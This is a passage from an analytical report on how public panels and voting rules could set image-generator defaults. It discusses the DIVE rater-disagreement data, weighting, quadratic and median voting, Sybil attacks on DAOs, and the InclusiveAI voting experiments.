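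Another version of the model was trained on everyone's comparisons, with each person weighted by their chance of selection. This version minimizes (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the average training loss on person i's comparisons, πᵢ is that person's chance of selection and k is the size of the panel. Someone with a 20% chance counts twice as much as someone with a 10% chance, however many comparisons each made. The objective for training on a single panel is the same when averaged over every panel the lottery could draw.

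An automated judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models' answers by the rules that Huang and colleagues had collected from Americans. The model trained on the panel beat the model trained on the unweighted pool 61.8% of the time, while the model trained on the weighted pool beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values, but representativeness doesn't easily explain why the panel model did so much better than the weighted model, since both had the same objective on average. They trained on only one panel, so chance in how it was drawn may have affected the result. The panel model also trained on its much smaller set of comparisons about 20 times, while the unweighted model went through its set twice, although shortening the panel model's training didn't change how the models ranked.

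The panel matched American statistics on seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. The panel model still beat a model trained on ratings from 230 people whom PRISM lists as its representative American sample. This makes it harder to attribute the panel model's advantage to better representation of Americans.

Recruiting through community organizations can reach more people from groups that would have only one or two members on a general panel, such as wheelchair users or speakers of a small language. It tends to leave out people who belong to no organization or who disagree with the organization's leaders, and those leaders may end up speaking for everyone. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool from outside image generation, which Allegheny County in the United States uses to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. In its documents,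 the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six project meetings, including three early ones held to gather feedback from "key external stakeholders". According to the paper, the families appear in the documents only as the subjects of data.

### What 637 people made of 1,000 pictures

DIVE, a dataset built mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, probably provides the most detailed evidence on how different people judge generated images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people through Prolific, a paid online panel, and sorted them by gender (two categories), age (three) and ethnicity (five) into 30 groups of nearly equal size. After quality checks, 637 people remained, and each of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs received about 32 judgments. Wang and colleagues analysed comments from the same 637 people.

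*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 630 raters. Its average scores for each group are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so it is an earlier account of the same ratings, not an independent confirmation.

The pictures came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people submitted harmless-looking prompts that led to harmful pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each entry. For DIVE, the researchers looked for entries on which these raters and the submitter disagreed. The submitter and all five raters had called the picture unsafe in 44% of the contest entries, but in 5.5% of the DIVE sample. The sample includes 450 prompt-picture pairs about bias, 300 sexually explicit ones and 250 violent ones.

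Agreement among the 637 raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This means they disagreed about 76% as much as they would have by chance. This is low, but the researchers chose the pictures because they were contested. People would probably agree more about ordinary output.

The average harm scores, from 0 to 4, differed by ethnicity:

| | Black | South Asian | East Asian | Latinx | White |
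|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to self | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Harm to others | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.15 |

Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how often a person from one group would give a higher score than a person from another, comparing people who were alike in their other traits and had judged pictures on the same topic. A probability of 0.5 means no difference, and such tests conventionally count a tie as half. For harm to self, the probability was 0.55 that a woman gave a higher score than a man, and 0.57 that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater. The largest reported age difference was between Gen Z (18 to 27) and Gen X (44 and over), where the probability was 0.503, or almost no difference.

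The gaps narrowed to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters when people judged harm to others. A company that wants to know whether women and men experience its pictures differently should therefore ask raters about harm to themselves, because asking them to guess how others would react hides part of the difference.

The researchers also simulated the small panels that companies often use. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the pictures that one panel would probably call unsafe and the other safe. Of the 450 bias pictures, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would have passed. The choice of raters would therefore not change most verdicts, but 6% of contested cases is a lot for a service that makes millions of pictures a day.

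### When a group has a view of its own

An average score can't show whether the members of a group think alike. For this, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index, which comes from *GRASP* (2023). The index is the agreement among a group's members divided by their agreement with outsiders:

index = agreement inside the group ÷ agreement with outsiders

Above 1, members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Below 1, they agree with outsiders more than with each other.

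| Group | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z, Black | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Millennial, Black | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| White women | 0.293 | 0.258 | 1.14 |
| All Black raters | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| Gen X, East Asian | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 |

The two highest values belong to younger Black raters, and both are among the few results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The value for all Black raters also remained significant. Rastogi and colleagues explained in 2024 that this group's index was high because its members agreed unusually little with everyone else, while agreeing with each other about as much as anyone did. Younger Black raters did agree more among themselves.

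Because the index is a ratio, it can be high when both numbers are low. Agreement among Gen Z Black raters was only 0.326, so one of them would be a poor guide to the others' views, even though the group has the most distinctive view in the study. The index can also fall well below 1. A table in *GRASP* lists groups from another dataset with values near 0.6, including one whose members' agreement was 0.06 with each other and 0.10 with outsiders.

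The researchers argue that combinations of traits reveal more cohesive groups than single traits do, but this is true of only some combinations. Of the 15 groups defined by age and ethnicity, five had an index below 1, and the combinations of gender and age showed no significant results.

### Trained raters and imitation raters

Companies usually rely on raters who apply a written policy. In DIVE, only 24% of the pictures were called unsafe by a majority of the policy raters. In particular, they missed many bias-related pictures that the panel called unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that existing safety evaluations may have blind spots. In their 2024 account, a quarter of the pictures were safe according to most of the policy raters but unsafe according to the panel. But the policy raters called some violent pictures unsafe that the panel did not.

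However, the 24% figure results from how the researchers chose the pictures. In 759 of the 1,000 pairs, no more than two of the five policy raters had said "unsafe", which leaves 241 with an unsafe majority. In the full contest collection, the policy raters had found 53% of the entries unsafe. The comparison therefore shows that many people see harm in pictures that policy raters passed, but not how often policy raters miss harm in general. The panel's verdicts also used the higher of each person's two harm scores, which made the panel look more sensitive. And because the researchers didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, they couldn't separate the effect of those backgrounds from the effect of training.

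The researchers tested whether a small version of Google's Gemma model could imitate how each group would answer, which might spare a company from recruiting people. The model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.024 with people's ratings when the prompt gave no demographic information, and 0.23 when the prompt included a perspective to take, such as that of a Gen X Asian woman. Adding example ratings didn't help. The improvement to 0.23 may have little to do with demographics, because both prompts asked for a number from 0 to 4, but only the demographic one explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe.

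Stronger models still have this problem. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, rate how pleasant 900 photographs were. The models' ratings were close to the human average, with a typical correlation of 0.89. But when the researchers told the models to answer as a younger or older adult, their ratings changed in ways that had almost no relation to real age differences. After the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each picture was, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, while a perfect imitator could have reached about 0.6.

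On 54 sensitive pictures that people found pleasant, models simulating older adults lowered their ratings by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Real older people rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than younger people did, although that estimate is rough because only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or over. A company that relied on such models would have wrongly concluded that older people rate these pictures lower than younger people do.

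*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) likewise finds that written descriptions of people rarely make image-reading models answer like them. It cites an experiment with 40 people who had low vision. When the model was given a description of a person's eyesight, its agreement with that person was 0.59, no better than with a minimal prompt. Adding one of the person's answers raised the agreement to 0.70.

### Does a matching panel represent anyone?

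Rastogi and colleagues call demographic traits "a crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but their data support a more modest claim. Although groups differ on average, a probability of 0.55 means that if you repeatedly picked a woman and a man at random, the man would give the higher score nearly as often as the woman. Replacing ten men on a panel with ten women would probably raise the panel's average slightly, but the organizer could predict very little about how any one of the new members would vote.

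Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this kind of prediction on offensive text. An ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would rate online comments, then added each person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The predictions didn't improve significantly, and assigning people to groups at random worked just as well. The model had already learned from each person's earlier ratings, so the experiment shows that demographics add little when those ratings are available. Demographics may still help when they aren't.

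For images, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, tried the harder case of people with no record. They used ratings of how attractive photographs and paintings were, a question of taste rather than harm. Profiles with details such as age, gender and education were slightly worse at predicting how far a new person would depart from the average rating than assuming the same departure for everyone. A person's ratings of other pictures explained 18% to 31% of the variation. An organizer who wants a panel with a wide range of views would do better to ask people about a few sample pictures than to rely on their census categories.

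Differences in scores may not reflect differences in values. *CulturalFrames* (2025) gives the example of a picture of Chinese villagers at a porridge feast for the Laba Festival. Two people pointed out that it showed the wrong porridge, but one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5. Groups in DIVE also differed in how readily they used the ends of the scale.

The case for including the people depicted has a similar weakness. Using the same panel, Wang and colleagues found that groups rated pictures much the same whether or not the pictures showed their own identity. They report one exception, a picture from a prompt that invoked a racial slur, which every Black rater called safe and everyone else called unsafe. This is weak evidence, since each picture had only about six Black raters, but a majority vote would have overruled all of them on a slur against Black people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*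 (2026), which concerns slurs in text, warns against treating a community as a single voice, since its members also disagree about such words.

DIVE's recruitment limits what it can show about any wider public. Participants had to live in the United States or Britain, speak fluent English, have at least a technical or community college education, and have opted in to studies with harmful content. The last condition protects participants, but it excludes people who avoid such material, who may be the ones who would object to it most. The ethnic categories were broad, so an Iranian and a Korean could both count as East Asian. Trans men and trans women could take part, but the design did not include non-binary people.

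Demographic balance is still useful. A panel without any Black members would have missed the disagreement over the slur, and balance makes such omissions less likely. But it doesn't make the participants delegates, because nobody in the 30 groups chose these 637 people to speak for them.

### Half the panel, a twentieth of the population

DIVE's groups were equal in size, so White raters made up about a fifth of the panel, although most people in Britain and the United States are White. The panel's average is therefore not an estimate of British or American opinion. An organizer can correct for this by weighting, which means multiplying each person's answer by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel.

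Suppose a company asks whether its generator should refuse to draw comic caricatures of a religious minority. The minority makes up 5% of the population but 50% of a 400-person panel. Refusal is favoured by 80% of the minority and 40% of everyone else.

| | Minority | Everyone else | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| In favour | 160 | 80 | 240 (60%) |
| Weight per person | 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1 | 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 | |
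| Weighted number in favour | 16 | 152 | 168 (42%) |

Refusal wins with 60% of the unweighted answers but loses with 42% of the weighted ones. The 400 people gave the same answers in both cases, so the result depends on whether the company wanted to know the view of the population or of a panel in which the minority had half the seats.

Weighting changes the average less when the groups' scores are closer together. If White people were 60% of the population and the four other groups 10% each, the average score for harm to self in DIVE would fall only from about 0.96 to 0.87.

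One good reason to over-represent a small group is to learn what its members think. If the 400 participants were drawn at random from their groups, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A proportional panel would include only 20 members of the minority, with a margin of about 18 points. But the estimate for the whole population would be less precise with over-representation, with a margin of 6.5 points instead of about 5. A group with several seats can also show its internal disagreements, which a lone representative can't. For these purposes, the company should report the minority's answers separately and apply the weights before describing the views of the public as a whole.

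A company could also leave the weights off on purpose, because the minority has more at stake. Its members have to live with the caricatures, while most other people lose only jokes they might never have requested. This can be a fair argument, but it is political, and statistics can't settle how much more a member's vote should count. The company would have to announce and defend the extra influence before the vote, because if it waited until it had seen the weighted and unweighted results, it could pick the answer it preferred.

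Weighting also works only if the people who took part resemble the members of their group who didn't. If devout members of the minority refused to look at the caricatures and left, the remaining members would receive the devout members' share of the vote, and adjusting for religion would not reveal the problem. An organizer can reduce this risk by describing the pictures in words to people who don't want to see them. Weighting cannot represent a group with no participants, because there are no responses to weight.

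## How the votes are counted

The rule for combining votes can change a result as much as weighting the voters can. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) says that, unlike discussion, voting works with very large numbers of people and allows mathematicians to prove what a given rule will do. Those proofs usually assume that the options on the ballot are already fixed.

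### One vote each, or tokens to divide

Under one person, one vote, each participant picks one option, and an option's score is the number of people who picked it. The rule is easy to explain and check, but it gives someone who barely cares the same influence as someone who cares a great deal.

Token rules try to measure how much people care. Each participant receives tokens, which are units of voting power, and decides how many to put on each option. The simplest way to count is to add them up:

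score = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here t₁ is the number of tokens the first person put on the option, and so on. Someone with 100 tokens might put 60 on one option, 30 on another and 10 on a third. Sharma and colleagues used this kind of rule in their nurse-and-CEO experiments and called it weighted ranking, although participants divided tokens among the options rather than just ranking them.

A participant who wants to affect the result has little reason to divide tokens like this. If only two options have a realistic chance of winning, tokens on any other are wasted, so the best plan is to put all 100 on whichever of the two the participant prefers. People who report their preferences honestly therefore have less influence than people who exaggerate.

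Quadratic voting makes exaggeration expensive. Casting v votes for an option costs v² tokens, so t tokens buy √t votes:

score = √t₁ + √t₂ + … + √tₙ

The first vote takes 1 token, the second takes 3 more, and the ninth takes 17 more, so nine votes take 81 tokens in total and v votes take v². Suppose each vote on a question is worth u tokens to a voter. Buying v votes then brings a net benefit of uv − v², which is largest when v = u/2. Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes and spends four times as many tokens.

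In a hypothetical vote, ten people each have 100 tokens to spend on a series of questions. One question is whether a generator should stop putting a wheelchair in nearly every picture of "a disabled person". Seven people mildly oppose the change and spend 4 tokens each, saving the rest. Three strongly favour it and spend 81 each.

| Rule | Against | In favour | Result | Mild opponents needed to defeat the three |
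|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 7 | 3 | Rejected | 4 |
| Quadratic voting | 7 × 2 = 14 | 3 × 9 = 27 | Adopted | 14 |
| Adding up tokens | 7 × 4 = 28 | 3 × 81 = 243 | Adopted | 61 |

Quadratic voting gives an intense minority more influence than equal votes would, but less than adding up tokens would. By the formula above, a vote was worth 18 tokens to each of the three and 4 tokens to each of the seven, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, which is also the ratio of the votes they bought (9 and 2). The ratio of the tokens they spent is about 20 to 1, so adding up tokens would greatly overstate the difference in feeling. The table assumes that people spend the same amounts under both token rules, but the seven might well spend more if they knew that the organizer would add up the tokens.

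Whether the quadratic result is fairer depends on why the three care. If they are disabled people who are tired of the stereotype, their 27 votes reflect a stake the others may not have, and the organizer didn't have to decide in advance whose votes deserved extra weight. But three people determined to keep an insulting stereotype would also get 27 votes.

Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their experiments can't support this, because they compared quadratic voting with weighted ranking, not with one person, one vote.

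Quadratic voting also measures intensity only if tokens have some other use. If there is one yes-or-no question and leftover tokens are worthless, all ten people will spend all their tokens and buy 10 votes each. The proposal then fails by 70 to 30, the same proportions as in a head count. On a ballot with several options, people get more votes in total by spreading their tokens. A hundred tokens buy 10 votes for one option, but 25 tokens on each of four options buy 5 votes for each, or 20 altogether.

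### When some voters hold more tokens

Sharma and colleagues also tested a 20/80 distribution, in which 20% of participants held 80% of the tokens, as early adopters of a project might. Suppose two people hold 400 tokens each and eight hold 25 each. The two want a different default from the eight, and everyone spends all their tokens on this question.

If the tokens are added up, the two people win by 800 to 200. Quadratic voting produces a tie at 40 votes per side, because the two have 20 votes each and the eight have 5 each. If each person had one vote, the eight would win by 8 to 2.

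Quadratic voting limits the advantage of holding more tokens, but it can't make up for a very unequal distribution of them. The square root reduces a 16-fold advantage in tokens to a fourfold advantage in votes, so two people can still match eight. If one of the eight forgets to vote, the two win by 40 votes to 35.

The researchers argue that equal shares may leave a minority outvoted, and that giving some voters extra tokens could suit features that mainly benefit an underserved group, such as tools for blind people. This works only if members of that group receive the extra tokens. If the organizer rewards whoever signs up first, the tokens will probably go to people with spare time and an interest in technology.

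### Questions with a number for an answer

People can answer "Out of 100 pictures, how many should show a male nurse?" with a number instead of choosing from a list of options. The organizer can then put the answers in order and take the middle one, the median. If five people answer 1, 14, 14, 50 and 50, the median is 14, while the average is 25.8.

If one of the people who want 50 writes 100 to pull the result up, the average rises to 35.8, but the median stays at 14 because that person was already above the middle. Nobody can move the median closer to their own preference by exaggerating. The median also can't lose a majority vote to any other number, because at least half the voters want 14 or fewer and would oppose an increase, and at least half want 14 or more and would oppose a cut.

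These arguments depend on the assumption that voters like a number less the further it is from their favourite, which may be false for pictures of nurses. Someone could see one good reason for 14 and another for 50, yet dislike 30 because neither reason supports it. Using the median can also give a large minority nothing they voted for. If 51 of 100 voters answer 0 and 49 answer 50, the median is 0 and the generator never shows a male nurse. Using the average would give 24 or 25.

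With more than two categories, the medians for each category may not add up to 100. Suppose three voters divide 100 pictures of "a wedding" among Hindu, Christian and civil ceremonies, and each wants 80 pictures of a different kind and 10 of each of the others. The median for every kind is 10, which leaves 70 pictures unassigned. *Satisfactory Budget Division* (2025) reviews research on problems like this, such as how to divide a company's donations among charities. One solution is averaging, which gives each ceremony a third of the pictures, but voters can again gain by exaggerating.

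### Agreement across opposed groups

Some rules favour proposals that have support on both sides of a dispute. One way to do this is to multiply the share of support in each group:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Polis, the platform Huang and colleagues used to collect rules for a chatbot, groups participants by how they voted and then calculates a score of this kind.

Imagine 80 people who generally want varied pictures and 20 who generally want pictures to match the statistics. They consider two proposals for the nurse prompt:

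| Proposal | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Total supporters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show an even split | 90% | 10% | 74 | 0.09 |
| Add a control that lets users set the mix | 65% | 70% | 66 | 0.455 |

The even split has more supporters, but the control scores much higher when the groups' levels of support are multiplied. Multiplying protects the 20 from a default that almost all of them reject. It also gives them a veto, since a proposal with no support from one group scores zero. If each side rejects whatever the other suggests, the company's existing default stays in place, and one side may be happy with that.

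The result also depends on how the organizer or the software draws the groups. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (2025) examines the related problem of finding the most divisive proposals and proves that divisiveness is hard to define satisfactorily.

Another approach is to choose several winners. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a method for producing a short list of statements that proportionally represents the range of opinion. An organizer could use such a list to decide which settings to offer users.

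### Majorities that go in a circle

With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose the options are to match the workforce, to show an even split, or to ask the user each time. Three voters rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina values facts and hates interruptions | Workforce | Even split | Ask |
| Ben wants to challenge stereotypes | Even split | Ask | Workforce |
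| Chloe wants users to decide | Ask | Workforce | Even split |

Amina and Chloe prefer the workforce to an even split. Amina and Ben prefer an even split to asking. Ben and Chloe prefer asking to the workforce. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, even though every voter has a sensible and consistent ranking.

An organizer who knows these rankings can choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the workforce faces an even split first, the workforce wins and then loses to asking. If an even split faces asking first, the even split wins and then loses to the workforce. If the workforce faces asking first, asking wins and then loses to an even split.

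Other rules avoid the circle but have other faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet four reasonable conditions at once. It must give a consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit. It must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. It must order any two options based only on how people rank those two. And it must not let any single voter always get their way.

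In their earlier report on the Inclusive.AI platform, Sharma and colleagues cite another result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to the theorem, if three or more options can win and the outcome doesn't depend on chance, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter get a better result by voting dishonestly.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover token rules, because people who spend tokens reveal more than a ranking. The median avoids both problems as long as voters prefer numbers closer to their favourite. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* warns against concluding from impossibility results that every attempt must fail, and that seems right. These results do mean that an organizer has to accept some fault, and should announce the rule and the order of any rounds before anyone votes.

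### Fake accounts and borrowed voters

All these rules assume the organizer can tell how many people are voting. But in an online vote, one person may open many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

Under quadratic voting, 81 tokens in one account buy 9 votes. If someone splits them equally over nine accounts, the 9 tokens in each account buy 3 votes, for a total of 27. In general, splitting t tokens equally over n accounts gives n × √(t/n) = √(nt) votes, √n times as many as with one account. Splitting has no effect when the organizer adds up tokens instead.

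If every new account comes with free tokens, however, people can gain votes under any of these rules by creating fake accounts. Under quadratic voting, someone with nine accounts of 81 tokens each has 81 votes, while someone with one account has 9. Under one person, one vote, they have nine votes and one vote respectively. People could sign up for the Inclusive.AI platform by email, and the researchers' software then credited them with tokens. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that fake accounts and bots could interfere with such a system, and suggest biometric or physical ID checks in future.

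*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proved that charging for each account doesn't solve the problem. If each account costs c tokens to set up and use, an attacker gets the most votes by putting another c tokens in each one. A budget of a tokens then buys about a/(2√c) votes. With a charge of 1 token, 81 tokens buy about 40 votes and 8,100 tokens buy about 4,050, so a hundred times the tokens buys a hundred times the votes. For an honest person with a single account and no charge, a hundred times the tokens would buy only ten times the votes. Higher charges reduce the attacker's votes, but they never restore the square root's limit on large holders.

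The researchers also took the ten most recent proposals from each of five large blockchain organizations and calculated what it would cost to match all the votes cast. For Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average was $302.6 million when each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, it was about $75,000 for an attacker who split the tokens across multiple accounts. In a single account, that $75,000 would have bought only 0.38% of the necessary votes. The calculation assumes that nobody else reacts, though a visible attack might bring out more voters. But the gap is so large that quadratic voting without identity checks looks far easier to capture than the ordinary token voting it is supposed to improve on.

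Identity checks also have drawbacks. Bennett and colleagues describe systems that scan people's bodies, examine their social connections or collect several credentials from them. They identify three recurring problems: people give up privacy, those who can't or won't enrol lose their vote, and attackers can buy credentials from others. These problems would fall heavily on the groups that Sharma and colleagues wanted to include. An iris scan may not work for some blind people, and some participants from the Global South preferred not to disclose their politics because doing so can be risky in their countries. An organizer who keeps a list matching names to accounts could expose how participants voted.

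Ford (2026), in *Democratic Voting in DAOs*, describes a way to prevent people from voting twice by having them appear in person. Voters gather in a hall, the doors close, and each person receives one credential on the way out. If many halls do this at the same time, nobody can collect two. This requires no scan or passport, but it is hard on people who can't travel or get away at that hour. A mini-public chosen by lottery mostly avoids duplicate voting because the organizers know whom they invited.

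No identity check can tell whether a real person is voting on someone else's behalf. Ford gives the example of Idena, a network whose members had to solve puzzles at set times to prove that they were human. The puzzles apparently worked against automated accounts. But between 2019 and 2022, pools that paid real people to act as puppets increasingly dominated the network. Under quadratic voting, nine real people who don't care about the question are as useful to a buyer as nine fake accounts.

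Voters can also collude without paying anyone. Suppose one person cares only about how a generator depicts nurses, another cares only about how it depicts weddings, and each has 100 tokens. If they act separately, each buys 10 votes on one question. If they agree to spend 50 tokens apiece on each question, each person buys about 7 votes per question, so both causes get about 14. They both gain at the expense of voters who didn't make a deal.

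Sharma and colleagues admit that a black market in votes would be very hard to suppress. They point out that language models simulating voters could be stopped from trading votes, but models have so far been poor at imitating particular groups of people.

A secret ballot makes bribery harder because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Ford proposes a version for online votes in which each person gets a real credential and some fake ones that appear to work but don't count. A voter under pressure can hand over or use a fake. In a usability study, 96% of participants understood the idea and 76% created at least one fake credential, but only 53% said they would do so in reality.

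### What a DAO adds

Sharma and colleagues ran their votes through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that manages its proposals and votes with software, usually connected to a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep, which makes it hard to alter an entry secretly. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, can issue tokens, apply the voting rule and carry out the result. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), this lets members and outsiders check every vote and transaction.

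The main benefit of using a blockchain for a vote on image defaults would be that the organizer couldn't secretly change the count. Voters could also keep their names private. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), which applies DAO voting to a model that interprets political videos, notes that voters appear under blockchain addresses instead of their real names. But this privacy also makes fake accounts harder to detect.

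Some DAOs hold their votes outside the blockchain. In the Inclusive.AI experiments, smart contracts issued the tokens, but participants voted through a separate service, Snapshot. Balietti and colleagues explain that this is cheaper and easier to use, but that only the final result goes on the blockchain. One risk they list is that the organization may not honour the vote.

Automatic counting hasn't spread power widely in practice. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 DAOs using data from October 2026. Token holders in DAOs can delegate their votes to a representative. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 42% of the delegated voting power, the top ten controlled 98%, and two delegates were enough for a majority. Of the 38 DAOs that could reach their minimum turnout, or quorum, 24 had a delegate who could meet it alone. Meeting the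 quorum isn't enough to pass a proposal, and the study measured the capacity to control decisions, not actual collusion.

Turnout is also low. Votes amounted to about 4% of all tokens in the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal held 76.2% of the voting power. They also describe how a trader known as "Humpy" bought up tokens of Compound, a lending service, in 2024 and used them to pass a proposal to send part of its reserves to a vault the trader controlled.

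Concentrated power doesn't always change the outcome. *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?* (Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed, 2025) examined Decentraland, a virtual world whose users vote on how to run it. Although 15 of the 8,272 voters held more than half the voting power, winning options received on average 87% of the voting power and 76% of the individual votes, so most would also have won a head count. The most powerful voters didn't take part especially often. But about a fifth of the proposals only added or removed a place on a list of points of interest, and people would probably disagree more about how an image generator should depict them than about proposals like these.

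Most of this evidence comes from organizations whose tokens people can buy and sell. An organizer who gave everyone the same number of tokens and banned transfers would remove the main cause of concentration, but delegation could still concentrate power. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs and found that delegation, token registration and staking (locking tokens up) all helped to concentrate power. DAOs had introduced these features to improve security or participation. An organizer who allowed delegation in order to raise turnout could therefore end up with a few people deciding for everyone.

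A DAO also can't enforce a decision about a company's image generator, because the generator runs on the company's own computers, where a vote can't start a training run or change an instruction. A smart contract can send money it holds when members vote to spend it. Madhwal and colleagues describe how many DAOs still delay approved decisions so that people can inspect them, and how some have a council that can cancel them.

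*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that smart contracts generally affect only the blockchain, and that running AI models there would cost far too much. The survey describes ways to check computation done off the blockchain, including secure hardware and mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. If a company agreed to use these methods, voters could find out whether it was running the model it had promised, though its staff would still have to build that model.

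## Two experiments in which people voted on a model's behaviour

In 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues used a DAO to put the picture of the nurse and the CEO to a vote. They published the full study, InclusiveAI, in March 2026. The voters came from two groups that AI companies rarely consult. Round 1 had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and round 2 had 75 blind people living in the United States. Several of the same researchers ran a similar experiment in which 114 Americans voted on how a multimodal model should interpret a political video.

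### From a conversation to a ballot

The InclusiveAI session began with the picture, which DALL·E had made. A chatbot asked each participant whether they would want it presented in a different way. After they answered yes, no or maybe, the chatbot asked follow-up questions about what they valued and expected. Participants then discussed the topic in an online forum. The researchers had used a 56-person pilot to prepare suggested topics for anyone who didn't know how to start. Finally, participants voted on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model". The session took about an hour and paid $40.

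The platform assigned people at random to one of four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting and two used weighted ranking. Under each rule, one group received equal numbers of tokens and the other had a 20/80 distribution. Everyone chose among the same four options, which the researchers had derived from participants' discussions:

- Keep the current model
- Draw on more information about the user
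- Learn what each user prefers and act on it
- Attach flags or tags to requests

The ballot's wording was ambiguous. "Additional user information" could mean the user's country, for instance, and "track and apply" suggests learning from pictures the user has liked. A flag might be a label used to request a mix of men and women.

### What the two groups chose

The researchers calculated what share of their tokens each participant gave to each option, then averaged these shares within each group:

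| Group | People | Current model | User information | Track preferences | Flags or tags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1 (Global South)** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 26 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% | 90.2% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 84.0% |
| Weighted ranking, equal tokens | 27 | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% | 93.3% |
| Weighted ranking, 20/80 | 25 | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% | 92.8% |
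| **Round 2 (blind Americans)** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 20 | 12.1% | 21.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 94.5% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 10.8% | 21.0% | 32.1% | 34.4% | 98.3% |
| Weighted ranking, equal tokens | 18 | 5.3% | 17.7% | 36.3% | 40.7% | 100.0% |
| Weighted ranking, 20/80 | 18 | 10.7% | 27.8% | 38.1% | 22.3% | 98.9% |

Tracking preferences led in every group in round 1, while flags led in three of the four groups in round 2. Combining the four groups in round 2 puts tracking preferences slightly ahead, at 33.5% against 32.7% for flags, so the results don't clearly show that people in the Global South want a model that learns their tastes while blind Americans want explicit controls. The lead in round 1 is more convincing, at 31.9% against 24.1%.

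The most consistent result is that few people wanted to keep the current model. That option had the smallest share in seven of the eight groups and never got more than about 16% of the tokens, although an even split would have given it 25%. But the researchers had introduced the picture as an example of stereotypical bias, which probably reduced support for the current model.

In seven groups the shares add up to less than 100%, and in one of them 16% of the tokens are missing. Participants may have left tokens unspent, but Sharma and colleagues don't explain the gap. The gap is larger than the winning option's lead in several groups.

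We also can't tell from the averages which option won each vote, because they count everyone equally, while in the 20/80 groups a few people held most of the tokens. For example, 25 people in round 1 used weighted ranking with a 20/80 distribution, so five of them would have held 80% of the tokens. If those five each put 40% of their tokens on user information and 20% on tracking preferences, the other 20 must have given these options about 25% and 33% on average to produce the averages in the table. User information would then win with 37% of all tokens, against 23% for tracking preferences, even though tracking preferences has the higher average.

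Token shares can mislead under quadratic voting too, because the same number of tokens produces more votes when it comes from more people. In round 1, the same option had the highest average in all four groups. Sharma and colleagues wrote in their earlier report on the project that different voting arrangements "led to different winning outcomes", but that may be true only of the final tallies.

### Did the voting rule change what people chose?

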